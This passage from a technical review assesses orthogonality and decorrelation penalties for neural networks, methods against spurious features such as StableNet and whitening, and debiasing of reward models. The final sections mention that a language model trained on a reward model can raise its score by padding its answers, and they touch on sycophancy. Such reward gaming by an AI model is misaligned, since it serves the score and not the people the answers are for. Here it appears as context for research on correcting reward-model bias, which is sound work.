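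| Penalty | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.04 | 25.42 | 4.16 | 20.50 | 3.70 | 18.53 |
| Soft | 6.78 | 25.01 | 3.76 | 18.56 | 3.58 | 17.59 |
| Double-sided | 7.04 | 25.83 | 3.86 | 18.21 | 3.85 | 19.78 |
| Mutual coherence | 6.97 | 25.43 | 3.68 | 18.90 | 3.65 | 17.62 |
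| SRIP | 6.55 | 25.14 | 3.60 | 18.19 | 3.48 | 16.99 |

SRIP, which penalises only a layer's largest departure from orthogonality, did best in five of the six columns. Its gain on CIFAR-100 was 2.31 points for the Wide ResNet but only 0.28 for ResNet-110.

The double-sided penalty raised ResNeXt's error on CIFAR-100 by 1.25 points, while the soft penalty lowered it by 0.94. The two penalties differ only in strength, so either doubling $\lambda$ made a difference of 2.19 points or single runs vary by that much. Bansal and colleagues report repeated runs only for SRIP on the Wide ResNet, where the errors from three random starting points were within 0.03 points of each other. The table gives the best of the three, 3.60%. If other runs were as stable, the results must depend heavily on $\lambda$, and differences between the penalties may mostly reflect how well each was tuned.

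SRIP's results also depend on the schedule that nearly switched off weight decay and gradually reduced the penalty. Without this schedule, SRIP's gain on the Wide ResNet fell from 2.31 to 1.41 points on CIFAR-100 and from 0.56 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. The paper reports no control that alters the weight decay but omits the orthogonality penalty, so the results show that SRIP and its schedule together beat the standard recipe, but not that orthogonal weights caused the improvement.

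Bansal and colleagues also tried an older penalty on the square of the largest factor by which a layer stretches its input. Shrinking the weights lowers this penalty, even if they aren't at right angles to each other. On CIFAR-100, the penalty cut the error to 19.08% for the Wide ResNet and 17.27% for ResNeXt. These reductions were about three-fifths and four-fifths as large as SRIP's. Much of SRIP's benefit may therefore come from limiting how much layers stretch their inputs rather than from removing redundancy.

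On ImageNet, the paper reports top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes. SRIP cut it from 9.84% to 8.32% for ResNet-34, from 9.79% to 8.79% for a variant of that network, and from 7.02% to 6.87% for ResNet-50. The ResNet-34 baseline was weak, since that network usually has a top-5 error of about 8.6%. Measured against that figure, the gain would be about 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.5.

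### OrthoReg on residual networks

Rodríguez and colleagues added OrthoReg, which penalises the angles between weight vectors, to networks that already used weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation. They compared the resulting errors with published ones:

| Network | Dataset | Published error | Error with OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 6.61% | 6.29 ± 0.19% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 28.33 ± 0.5% |
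| Wide ResNet, May 2016 | CIFAR-10 | 4.37% | 4.32 ± 0.05% |
| Wide ResNet, May 2016 | CIFAR-100 | 20.40% | 19.50 ± 0.03% |
| Wide ResNet, November 2016 | CIFAR-10 | 3.89% | 3.69 ± 0.01% |
| Wide ResNet, November 2016 | CIFAR-100 | 18.85% | 18.56 ± 0.12% |

The Wide ResNets were trained with data augmentation. The paper lists ResNet-110 as trained without it, which may be a mistake, because Bansal and colleagues trained the same architecture with augmentation and got a higher error, 7.04%.

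The gain for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 is much smaller than the reported spread. On the Wide ResNet, the gain on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.90 to 0.29 points when the baseline improved. SRIP's error of 18.19% is 2.31 points below the baseline of Bansal and colleagues but only 0.66 points below the stronger one from November 2016.

Both penalties made little difference on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. OrthoReg lowered the error of a Wide ResNet with dropout from 1.64% to 1.54%, and SRIP lowered the error of another Wide ResNet from 1.63% to 1.56%.

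### Tests by other researchers

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Orthogonality Module*, object that earlier papers tested orthogonality penalties only on top of other regularisation, which hides how much the penalties contribute. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without the conventional combination of weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation:

| Penalty | Accuracy without conventional regularisation | Accuracy with it |
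|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 96.3% |
| SRIP | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| OrthoReg | Did not converge | 96.2% |
| Their own module | 89.8% | 96.5% |

SRIP gained half a point when used without the conventional methods, but adding it to them brought no gain. The two columns also differ in learning rate, so the gap between them isn't due to regularisation alone.

They found a similar pattern for PointNet, a fully connected network that classifies three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. They tested the two versions of SRIP in the code that Bansal and colleagues released. Without other regularisation, the first version raised accuracy from 84.0% to 84.9%, and the second raised it to 85.8%. With conventional regularisation, the first lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 85.6%, and the second raised it to 86.3%. On MNIST digits converted to points, SRIP alone lowered accuracy from 97.7% to about 93%. All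 these figures are the best test accuracies during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties can add little orthogonality because filters become nearly orthogonal without them. They measured the angles between filters in 23 pretrained networks, all trained without an orthogonality penalty, and found that the angles clustered closely around 90°. In their view, orthogonality mainly makes training faster and more stable.

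Wu and colleagues provide the most useful figures on variation between runs. They trained seven residual networks three times each, with random crops and flips. Their "strict" penalty treats cosines and lengths separately, and their "relaxed" version exempts the most similar pairs of filters. Some of the accuracies, with standard deviations, were:

| Penalty | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
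|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.25 ± 0.17% | 77.43 ± 0.16% | 79.32 ± 0.16% |
| Soft | 93.30 ± 0.16% | 77.82 ± 0.17% | 79.82 ± 0.13% |
| SRIP | 93.47 ± 0.15% | 77.71 ± 0.22% | 80.11 ± 0.12% |
| Strict | 93.15 ± 0.19% | 78.10 ± 0.12% | 79.71 ± 0.21% |
| Relaxed | 93.51 ± 0.08% | 78.48 ± 0.15% | 80.21 ± 0.11% |

With three runs per method and a standard deviation of about 0.16, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.13 points. SRIP's gain of 0.79 on the Wide ResNet is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its gain of 0.22 on ResNet-56 could be. The relaxed penalty's lead of 0.10 over SRIP on the Wide ResNet is smaller than the standard error, so it is very weak evidence that the relaxed penalty is better.

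The results are also evidence against the idea that similar filters limit accuracy. In the main layers of ResNet-56, the strict penalty brought filters closer to right angles than SRIP or the soft penalty did, yet gave the lowest accuracy. The relaxed penalty, which does not penalize the most similar pairs, did best on all seven networks. However, it has more settings to tune, and most of its leads over the next best method are small. Achour and colleagues likewise report a trade-off between accuracy and orthogonality with the convolutional penalty on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

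Kim and Yun (2022) report more positive results in *Revisiting Orthogonality Regularization*. In their experiments, penalties on flattened filters consistently outperformed weight decay and penalties on the largest singular value, and their own version, which covers both rows and columns, worked best. Their published code has an option to switch off weight decay in the penalised layers, so it could be used to test one part of the confounding in the SRIP experiments. It also includes newer forms of augmentation, such as mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

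A penalty's success has depended a good deal on who tested it. These are the changes in accuracy on Wide ResNet 28-10:

| Penalty and dataset | Tested by its proposers | Tested by proposers of another method |
|---|---|---|
| SRIP, CIFAR-100 | +2.31 points (Bansal and colleagues) | +0.79 points (Wu and colleagues) |
| SRIP, CIFAR-10 | +0.56 points (Bansal and colleagues) | −0.1 points (Zhang and colleagues) |
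| OrthoReg, CIFAR-10 | +0.20 points (Rodríguez and colleagues) | −0.1 points (Zhang and colleagues) |

In each of these papers, the proposed method performed best. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune its rivals, so the true effects could lie between the two columns.

### Feature and weight penalties on ImageNet

Laakom and colleagues compared WLD-Reg, their penalty on similar activations, with both DeCov and several weight penalties. They applied the feature penalties to the last hidden layer of four networks with batch normalisation and standard augmentation. The paper does not specify weight decay or dropout for these runs. The ImageNet errors, in per cent, included:

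| Penalty | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet50 | ResNeXt50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.84 | 22.42 | 22.70 | 22.33 |
| DeCov | 23.62 | 22.68 | 22.57 | 22.31 |
| WLD-Reg, Direct | 23.24 | 21.95 | 22.25 | 22.14 |
| WLD-Reg, Det | 23.34 | 21.75 | 22.44 | 21.87 |
| WLD-Reg, Logdet | 23.32 | 21.96 | 22.40 | 22.04 |
| OrthoReg | 24.23 | 22.70 | 22.80 | 23.10 |

DeCov lowered the error by 0.22 points on ResNet-50 and raised it by 0.26 on Wide-ResNet50. Averaged over the four networks, it lowered the error by only 0.03 points. OrthoReg did worse than no penalty on all four, while every version of WLD-Reg did better, by 0.19 to 0.67 points.

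The paper gives no spread between runs for ImageNet, but an improvement on all four networks is unlikely to be luck. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because Laakom and colleagues set the penalty strength to 0.001 for every method, and the same value can have a much stronger effect in one method than in another. Rodríguez and colleagues had chosen OrthoReg's strength by grid search, so a better value might have improved OrthoReg's results here. Laakom and colleagues also tried other strengths for WLD-Reg on ResNet-50, and the best reached 23.09%.

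WLD-Reg also penalizes squared activations, which may help by itself, as the variance penalty did in Choi and colleagues' experiments. The WLD-Reg paper's tables do not include a network with this term alone, so the gains cannot confidently be credited to diversity.

The reduction in the generalisation gap makes the benefit look larger than it was. For ResNet-50, the Direct version reduced the gap from 2.87 to 1.15 points. Of that 1.72-point reduction, 0.60 came from lower test error and 1.12 from higher training error.

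### Noisy labels and networks without convolutions

Laakom and colleagues chose the penalty strengths for their CIFAR tests on validation data and averaged the results over three runs. They trained the networks with weight decay and standard data augmentation. DeCov reduced ResNeXt's error by 0.11 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 points on CIFAR-100. Both reductions were about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. The best versions of WLD-Reg reduced the error by 0.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 points on CIFAR-100.

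They also trained ResNet-50 with 20% or 40% label noise, meaning that this share of the training labels was corrupted. A network can fit corrupted labels only by memorising them, so this is a direct test of whether a penalty discourages memorisation:

| Penalty | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
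| None | 8.28 ± 0.41% | 14.38 ± 0.29% | 19.40 ± 0.80% | 33.39 ± 0.42% | 45.11 ± 0.52% | 48.81 ± 0.57% |
| DeCov | 8.03 ± 0.11% | 13.75 ± 0.19% | 17.60 ± 0.66% | 32.26 ± 0.22% | 41.93 ± 0.40% | 48.23 ± 0.48% |
| WLD-Reg, Logdet | 7.65 ± 0.10% | 13.01 ± 0.40% | 17.24 ± 0.31% | 31.99 ± 0.05% | 39.97 ± 0.19% | 46.52 ± 0.22% |

With 20% noise on CIFAR-100, DeCov cut the error by 3.2 points and WLD-Reg by 5.1, far more than the variation between runs. But DeCov's gain with 40% noise was only 0.6 points, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with the noise.

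The baseline was poor even with clean labels. Wu and colleagues' unpenalised ResNet-50 had an error of 22.57% on CIFAR-100, almost 11 points lower. They trained on 45,000 images rather than 40,000, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Either feature penalty might help less with a better training recipe.

Laakom and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer and gMLP, which divide an image into patches and process them mostly with fully connected layers, without convolutions or standard attention. With weight decay, augmentation and early stopping, the average errors on CIFAR-10 over ten runs were:

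| Penalty | MLP-Mixer | gMLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.93% | 22.26% |
| DeCov | 24.10% | 22.00% |
| WLD-Reg, Det | 22.66% | 21.62% |
| WLD-Reg, Logdet | 22.84% | 21.56% |

DeCov again had little consistent effect. WLD-Reg improved both networks, but they still made several times as many errors as the residual networks of Bansal and colleagues.

*Role of Orthogonality Constraints in Improving Properties of Deep Networks* (2020) applies an earlier penalty on features to the last convolutional layers and the pooled features, and describes the improvement on CIFAR-10 as marginal in every setting.

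### Transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) merges features from several layers of such a network into one representation and penalises correlations within it. The penalty improved accuracy by up to 1.5 points on an aircraft dataset, 0.8 on food and 0.6 on cars. These are the best results from a search over seven penalty strengths, so they overstate the gain to expect from a strength chosen in advance. Average accuracy improved over a 50-fold range of strengths, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of strength. Merging layers may itself create redundancy, so an ordinary vision transformer might benefit less from the penalty.

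*ORION* (2026) encourages orthogonality by penalising similarity between the vectors that a vision-language model uses to represent class names. The penalty raised average accuracy on 11 datasets from 65.4% to 66.5%, but a very strong penalty lowered it to 64.7%. Exact whitening of the vectors lowered accuracy on most datasets. These results concern the separation of class names rather than redundancy among hidden units.

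*ERMoE* (2025) adds an orthogonality penalty to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its many subnetworks. In short training runs on a tenth of ImageNet, the combined validation loss was lowest at a penalty strength of 0.00005 and higher at weaker and stronger settings. If the combined loss includes the penalty, some of the rise at high strengths may come from the penalty itself.

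*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) also uses the name OrthoReg, but for a method of fine-tuning vision transformers so that researchers can later add or remove skills by adding or subtracting weight changes. Its main tests measure how well this works, rather than whether the penalty reduces overfitting on a single task.

The most controlled evidence on transformers comes from exact constraints rather than penalties. Hu and colleagues repeated their language-model comparison on a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. As with the language models, controlling the lengths of the weight vectors improved on ordinary Muon, and also making the vectors orthogonal brought no further improvement.

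## Decorrelation against spurious features

A core feature predicts the label wherever people use the model, while a spurious feature predicts it in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If most training photographs of waterbirds show them over water, the background is a spurious feature. A covariance penalty treats core and spurious features alike, so it may not remove the spurious ones. Besides decorrelation, the more successful methods reweight the training examples, assume that spurious features have high variance, or use labels for the spurious attribute.

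### Covariance through the label

Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1 equally often, the core feature $c$ always equals the label, and the spurious feature $a$ equals it in 90% of examples. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. They vary together only because both follow the label. Shrinking either feature lowers a penalty on this covariance by the same amount, so only the task loss can favour the core feature, and it may not if the spurious feature is easier to learn.

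A class-wise penalty such as cw-CR doesn't help here. The core feature is constant within each class, so its covariance with the spurious feature is already zero.

The Identical Output Network theorem shows that a layer with no nonlinearity can also remove the covariance by mixing the features, without changing the network's output. For example, the layer can output $c$ and $a-0.8c$, whose covariance is zero in the training data but −0.8 in new data where $a$ and $c$ are independent.

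*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that if two factors are correlated in the training data, no network can encode them in independent parts of its representation, even with labels for both.

### Two digits side by side

Cogswell and colleagues tested DeCov on a deliberately biased dataset. Each image contained two MNIST digits side by side, and the network had to classify both. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, while a left digit from 5 to 9 could come with any right digit. When the left digit was 4 or lower, the network could therefore rule out half the answers for the right one. In the test images, the two digits were unrelated.

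Both predictions used the same layer of 500 hidden units, where Cogswell and colleagues applied DeCov, dropout or both. The average test accuracies over four runs were:

| | Left digit | Right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.94 ± 0.18% | 96.75 ± 0.24% |
| Dropout | 98.45 ± 0.04% | 97.39 ± 0.20% |
| DeCov | 98.74 ± 0.03% | 97.99 ± 0.12% |
| Both | 98.59 ± 0.12% | 97.81 ± 0.07% |

DeCov raised accuracy by 0.80 points on the left digit and 1.24 points on the right. Cogswell and colleagues take the larger gains on the right digit as evidence that DeCov corrects for the bias. But the network made more errors on the right digit without DeCov. DeCov removed 39% of the errors on the left digit and 38% of those on the right, so its proportional effect was about the same. It made 19% fewer errors than dropout on the left digit and 23% fewer on the right, which only slightly supports their interpretation.

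The right digit may also have been harder because its frequencies are uneven, which can lower accuracy by itself. The rule for choosing it makes each digit from 5 to 9 appear on the right in 15% of the training images, and each digit from 0 to 4 in only 5%. The left digit provides as much information about the right one as the right does about the left, because the information two variables share is the same in both directions. Cogswell and colleagues say the left digit is more informative, because less uncertainty remains about the right digit once the left is known. But less uncertainty remains only because the right digit's uneven frequencies make it easier to guess in the first place.

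The experiment therefore shows that DeCov improved accuracy on biased data, but it doesn't show that reduced reliance on the other digit caused the improvement. A more direct test would compare accuracy on test images that follow the training rule with accuracy on those that break it.

### Changing the weights of examples

Another approach removes the correlation from the training data instead of from the features. In the example with $c$ and $a$, we can give each data point where the two features disagree nine times the weight of one where they agree, so that each group has half the total weight. The spurious feature is then uncorrelated with both the core feature and the label, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

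Reweighting makes the data less informative overall. With these weights, an average over 1,000 examples is about as precise as an equally weighted average over 360. If the spurious feature matched the label in every example, no weights could separate the two.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, introduced StableNet, which looks for suitable weights without knowing which features are spurious. Since it has no labels for the spurious attributes, it tries to make all pairs of features independent. To detect nonlinear dependence as well as correlation, it passes each feature through several random functions of the form

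$$h(x)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega x+\phi)$$

where $\omega$ comes from a standard Gaussian and $\phi$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. These functions are called random Fourier features. If two features are independent, every function of one has zero covariance with every function of the other. Zhang and colleagues report that five random functions per feature are enough to judge independence.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the lists of random functions for features $A$ and $B$, and let $w_i$ be the weight of example $i$. StableNet calculates

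$$\hat\Sigma_{AB;w}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(w_iu(A_i)-\overline{wu(A)}\right)^\top\left(w_iv(B_i)-\overline{wv(B)}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the examples. It chooses positive weights with an average of 1 that minimise the sum of the squared entries of this matrix over all pairs of features. The network then takes a training step on the weighted loss, which changes the features, and StableNet updates the weights again. At test time the network needs no weights.

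In this formula each weight multiplies both features, so its effect is squared. If we apply the formula directly to $c$ and $a$, without the random functions, the covariance is zero when the examples that disagree have three times the weight of the others, not nine. The correlation between $c$ and $a$ under the weighted loss then falls from 0.8 to only 0.5.

A single batch is too small to represent the dependence in the whole dataset. StableNet therefore keeps running averages of features and sample weights from earlier batches, and includes them when it chooses the sample weights for the current batch. Without these saved features, accuracy differed noticeably more between runs in tests on NICO, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts.

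Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on images from domains that were missing from the training data. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same categories, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. In the unequal tests, one training domain had five times as many images as each of the others. The average accuracies were:

| Test | ResNet-18 | Best other method | StableNet |
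|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, equal domains | 79.90% | 85.15% | 84.69% |
| PACS, unequal domains | 72.93% | 76.06% | 79.66% |
| VLCS, equal domains | 72.48% | 76.18% | 77.65% |
| VLCS, unequal domains | 61.54% | 64.54% | 67.99% |
| NICO, unequal contexts | 51.71% | 57.59% | 59.76% |

A test with digits on photographic backgrounds gives better evidence that StableNet counters spurious features. In training, each digit had its own dominant background, which mostly appeared behind a different digit at test time. StableNet's accuracy was 0.4 points higher than an ordinary network's with random backgrounds (97.35% vs. 96.93%), and 9.4 points higher when 95% of a digit's training images had the dominant background (75.46% vs. 66.11%).

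A version of StableNet that removed only linear correlations was less accurate on NICO than the full version. This suggests that nonlinear dependence between features matters, and a covariance penalty would not remove it either.

Making all features independent also has a disadvantage, because core features depend on each other, such as a dog's ears and nose, which usually appear together. Sample weights that make core features independent of each other leave the data less informative without reducing any bias. In the extreme case where two features both equal the label, weights can make them independent only by giving one class all the weight. StableNet's gains suggest that the lost information was not a serious problem in these tests.

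*Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) extends the approach to recommendation and describes a version for graph neural networks. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that, under mild conditions, independent features guarantee stable predictions in least-squares regression and binary classification. In *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use the same random functions and weights when they delete people's data from a trained model without retraining it. Deletions can change the distribution of the data, so they want a model that still works afterward.

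### Whitening before a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted on the fixed features of a trained network. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that probes rely more on features with high variance, which are often spurious. Whitening the features before fitting the probe removes this tendency and requires no labels for the spurious attribute.

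Their argument starts with the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still classify every training example correctly by a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i\ge1\ \text{for every } i$$

When a linear classifier can separate the classes, logistic regression trained by gradient descent converges to the direction of this solution. So does logistic regression with weight decay as the decay approaches zero.

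Features with large values need only small weights. A core feature of 1 or −1 needs a weight of 1 to reach the required margin, and that weight adds 1 to $\|w\|^2$. A spurious feature of 5 or −5 needs a weight of 0.2, which adds only 0.04. The spurious feature gets 10% of the examples wrong, but with enough irrelevant features the classifier can memorise those examples. If memorising them takes small enough weights, relying on the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions gives a smaller $\|w\|^2$ than relying on the core feature.

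Redundant units give a feature the same advantage. If 25 units output the same feature with values of 1 and −1, each unit needs a weight of 0.04, and the squared weights again add up to 0.04. A linear probe therefore favors a spurious feature that many units copy over a core feature that only one unit detects.

In general, let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along the $k$-th eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and $v_k$ the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. Then

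$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

so directions with high variance are cheap to use. Whitening makes every non-zero $\lambda_k$ equal to 1. Holstege and colleagues show that ordinary weight decay creates the same preference for high variance, and that whitening removes it there too. Scaling each feature separately to unit variance is not enough, since the 25 copies would still share a direction with a variance of 25.

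They also prove what happens in a simple model. The core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The spurious feature is an attribute plus noise of the same size, all multiplied by a scale $\gamma$, and the attribute has a correlation of $\rho$ with the label. There are also $q$ features that contain only noise. As $q$ and the number of examples $n$ grow, with $q/n$ approaching a constant above 1, the max-margin classifier on whitened data gives the original core and spurious features weights that approach

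$$w_c=\frac{\zeta-\rho^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2},\qquad w_s=\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{\gamma(\zeta^2-\rho^2)},\qquad \zeta=1+\sigma^2$$

For noise of 0.1, a label correlation of 0.8 and a scale of 5, $\zeta$ is 1.01 and the weights are

$$w_c=\frac{1.01-0.64}{1.0201-0.64}\approx0.973,\qquad w_s=\frac{0.8\times0.01}{5\times0.3801}\approx0.0042$$

Multiplied by the scale of 5, the spurious weight contributes about 0.021 to the prediction, 46 times less than the core feature.

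Ordinary linear regression of the label on the two features would give the same weights. Whitening therefore removes the advantage of high variance, but the classifier still gives more weight to whichever feature predicts the training labels better. If the noise in both features is 1 instead of 0.1, the core feature contributes 0.40 and the spurious one 0.24. If only the core feature has that much noise, the core feature contributes 0.27 and the spurious one 0.58, so the spurious feature dominates. The theorem assumes equal noise, which rules out this last case.

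Whitening can also magnify irrelevant features when there are about as many of them as examples, because the sample then hardly varies in some directions. In the same model, the theorem implies that the noise features add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.10 to each new prediction when $q$ is twice $n$. When $q$ exceeds $n$ by 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.99, as large as the core feature's contribution. Holstege and colleagues therefore whiten with a "shrinkage" estimate of the covariance matrix, which adjusts each eigenvalue to allow for sampling error. On real datasets, using this estimate made no statistically significant difference.

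They tested whitening on three standard benchmarks:

- In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious attribute is a background of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds over land.
- In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.
- In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word in the second sentence, which is more common in contradictions.

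The main measure was worst-group accuracy, where each group combines a label with a value of the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points compared with using the features unchanged, and by 23.6 points compared with scaling each feature separately. Worst-group accuracy also improved significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. Average accuracy over all groups rose on both image datasets. The image results are averages over ten runs. Holstege and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay without using group labels.

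The MultiNLI result illustrates the main assumption, that spurious features are the high-variance ones. After whitening, the probe relied on directions with lower variance, but its worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that the classifier may sometimes need them. They acknowledge that whitening does not help when the simple, high-variance features are the useful ones. In that case it could do harm, as in the work of Wadia and colleagues, where it removed information that networks needed to generalise.

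Results with newer networks were similar. Whitening added less to methods designed to deal with spurious features. Deep feature reweighting, one such method, fits the probe on data with equal numbers from each group. Whitening improved its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. With NeuronTune, another such method, whitening lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. Holstege and colleagues explain that these methods already reduce reliance on high-variance directions, so there is less of it for whitening to remove.

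### Penalties with a known attribute

If the training data include labels for an attribute, a penalty can target the features that vary with it instead of all correlated features. Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, introduced a penalty of this kind before DeCov. They trained autoencoders whose middle layer had two parts. One part, $\hat y$, learned to predict a known label, such as a facial expression. The other part, $z$, had no labels and could encode anything else that helped to reconstruct the image. Their cross-covariance penalty is

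$$\frac12\sum_{i,j}\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N(\hat y_i^n-\bar y_i)(z_j^n-\bar z_j)\right]^2$$

where $\bar y_i$ and $\bar z_j$ are averages over the batch. Unlike DeCov, it leaves covariances within each part alone and penalises only those between the two parts. Cheung and colleagues found that batches of 50 were large enough.

They tested the penalty on faces with seven labelled expressions, using 793 units for $z$. Without the penalty, information about the expression leaked into $z$, and changing the expression label had no effect on the reconstructed face. With it, changing the label changed the expression and left the person's identity mostly unchanged. The penalty was unnecessary when $z$ had fewer than 10 units, presumably because $z$ then had no room for redundant information, but such small networks were much harder to train. The evidence is mainly example images, since there was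 no standard measure of how well a network separates such factors.

*scCBGM* (2026) uses the same penalty in a model of single cells to separate known concepts from unknown factors. It shows mathematically that, to a first approximation, the two parts no longer vary together when their shared input changes along the directions found in the data.

If we know the attribute, we know which covariances to examine, but not how much of each is spurious. In the example from the start of this section, suppose we have labels for the attribute $a$ and penalise every feature's covariance with it. The core feature $c$ has a covariance of 0.8 with $a$, so the penalty weakens it too. A feature with zero covariance with $a$ can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with the label, compared with 1 for the core feature.

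Measuring the covariance within each class avoids this problem. The core feature is constant within a class, so its covariance with the attribute is zero. The spurious feature still varies, and its covariance with the attribute is $1-0.8^2=0.36$. Penalizing these covariances removes the spurious feature and keeps the core feature, but it requires attribute labels. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* recommends a stricter version, which requires parts of the representation to be independent given the correlated attributes.

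### Reward models and answer length

People have tried to remove a known attribute, answer length, from reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers use a reward model to train a language model to give answers that score highly. Raters often prefer longer answers, so the language model can raise its score by padding its answers without improving them.

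*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$, both computed from the same features. The sum of the two scores learns to predict people's preferences. Training also minimises

$$|\rho(r_Q,\ell)|-\rho(r_L,\ell)+|w_Q^\top w_L|$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the two outputs' weight vectors, which have a fixed length. This pushes the correlation between quality and length towards zero, and makes the length score follow length as closely as possible. It also pushes the weight vectors towards right angles. The language model then trains on the quality score alone.

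The correlation between the quality score and length fell to −0.03. The accuracy of the reward models on held-out preferences was:

| | All pairs | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN was more accurate than the ordinary reward model when people preferred the shorter answer, but it was still wrong on most of those pairs. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of all pairs. The accuracies in the table imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. Much of the preference for length therefore remained even though the correlation was almost zero. This is possible because the correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, while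 people and reward models compare answers to the same prompt.

ODIN still led to better language models. At the same average answer length, GPT-4 rated models trained with ODIN higher than models trained with an ordinary reward model, provided the answers averaged at least 210 tokens. In a smaller comparison, eight students also preferred ODIN's answers. Subtracting a length penalty from the ordinary reward also helped, but less. All these tests used Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023.

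A longer answer may be better because it contains useful detail, in which case removing the influence of length also removes part of the quality signal. If true quality has a correlation of $r$ with length, any score uncorrelated with length has a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ with quality. This limit is 0.95 for $r=0.3$ and 0.8 for $r=0.6$. ODIN's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, although the preferences alone don't show how many of those answers were better.

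Later methods measure the attribute differently. *CoLD* (2025) applies a similar correlation penalty to reward models that score individual steps of a mathematical solution, and trains a separate estimator to capture the effect of step length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) replaces the number of tokens with a label for whether the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one. This label compares answers to the same prompt, so it should avoid the problem with pooled correlations. The paper uses similar labels for format and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

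### Projecting out directions

A spurious attribute can also be removed from a trained model by projection. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for reward models. To find a direction for length, they collected pairs of correct answers to the same mathematics question, one concise and one wordy. They subtracted the model's average features for the concise answers from those for the wordy ones, and scaled the result to a unit vector $p$. The projection then replaces the features $h$ with

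$$h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

which contains nothing along $p$. Because both answers in each pair are correct, the direction should describe length rather than correctness. The pairs serve the same purpose as measuring covariance within a class.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. An older one favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones favoured concise answers, even when those answers were wrong. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Projecting out the length direction reduced both biases without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It also reduced the models' bias against answers that express uncertainty. It worked less well for sycophancy and for preferences between the writing styles of different language models, because a single direction doesn't fully capture them.

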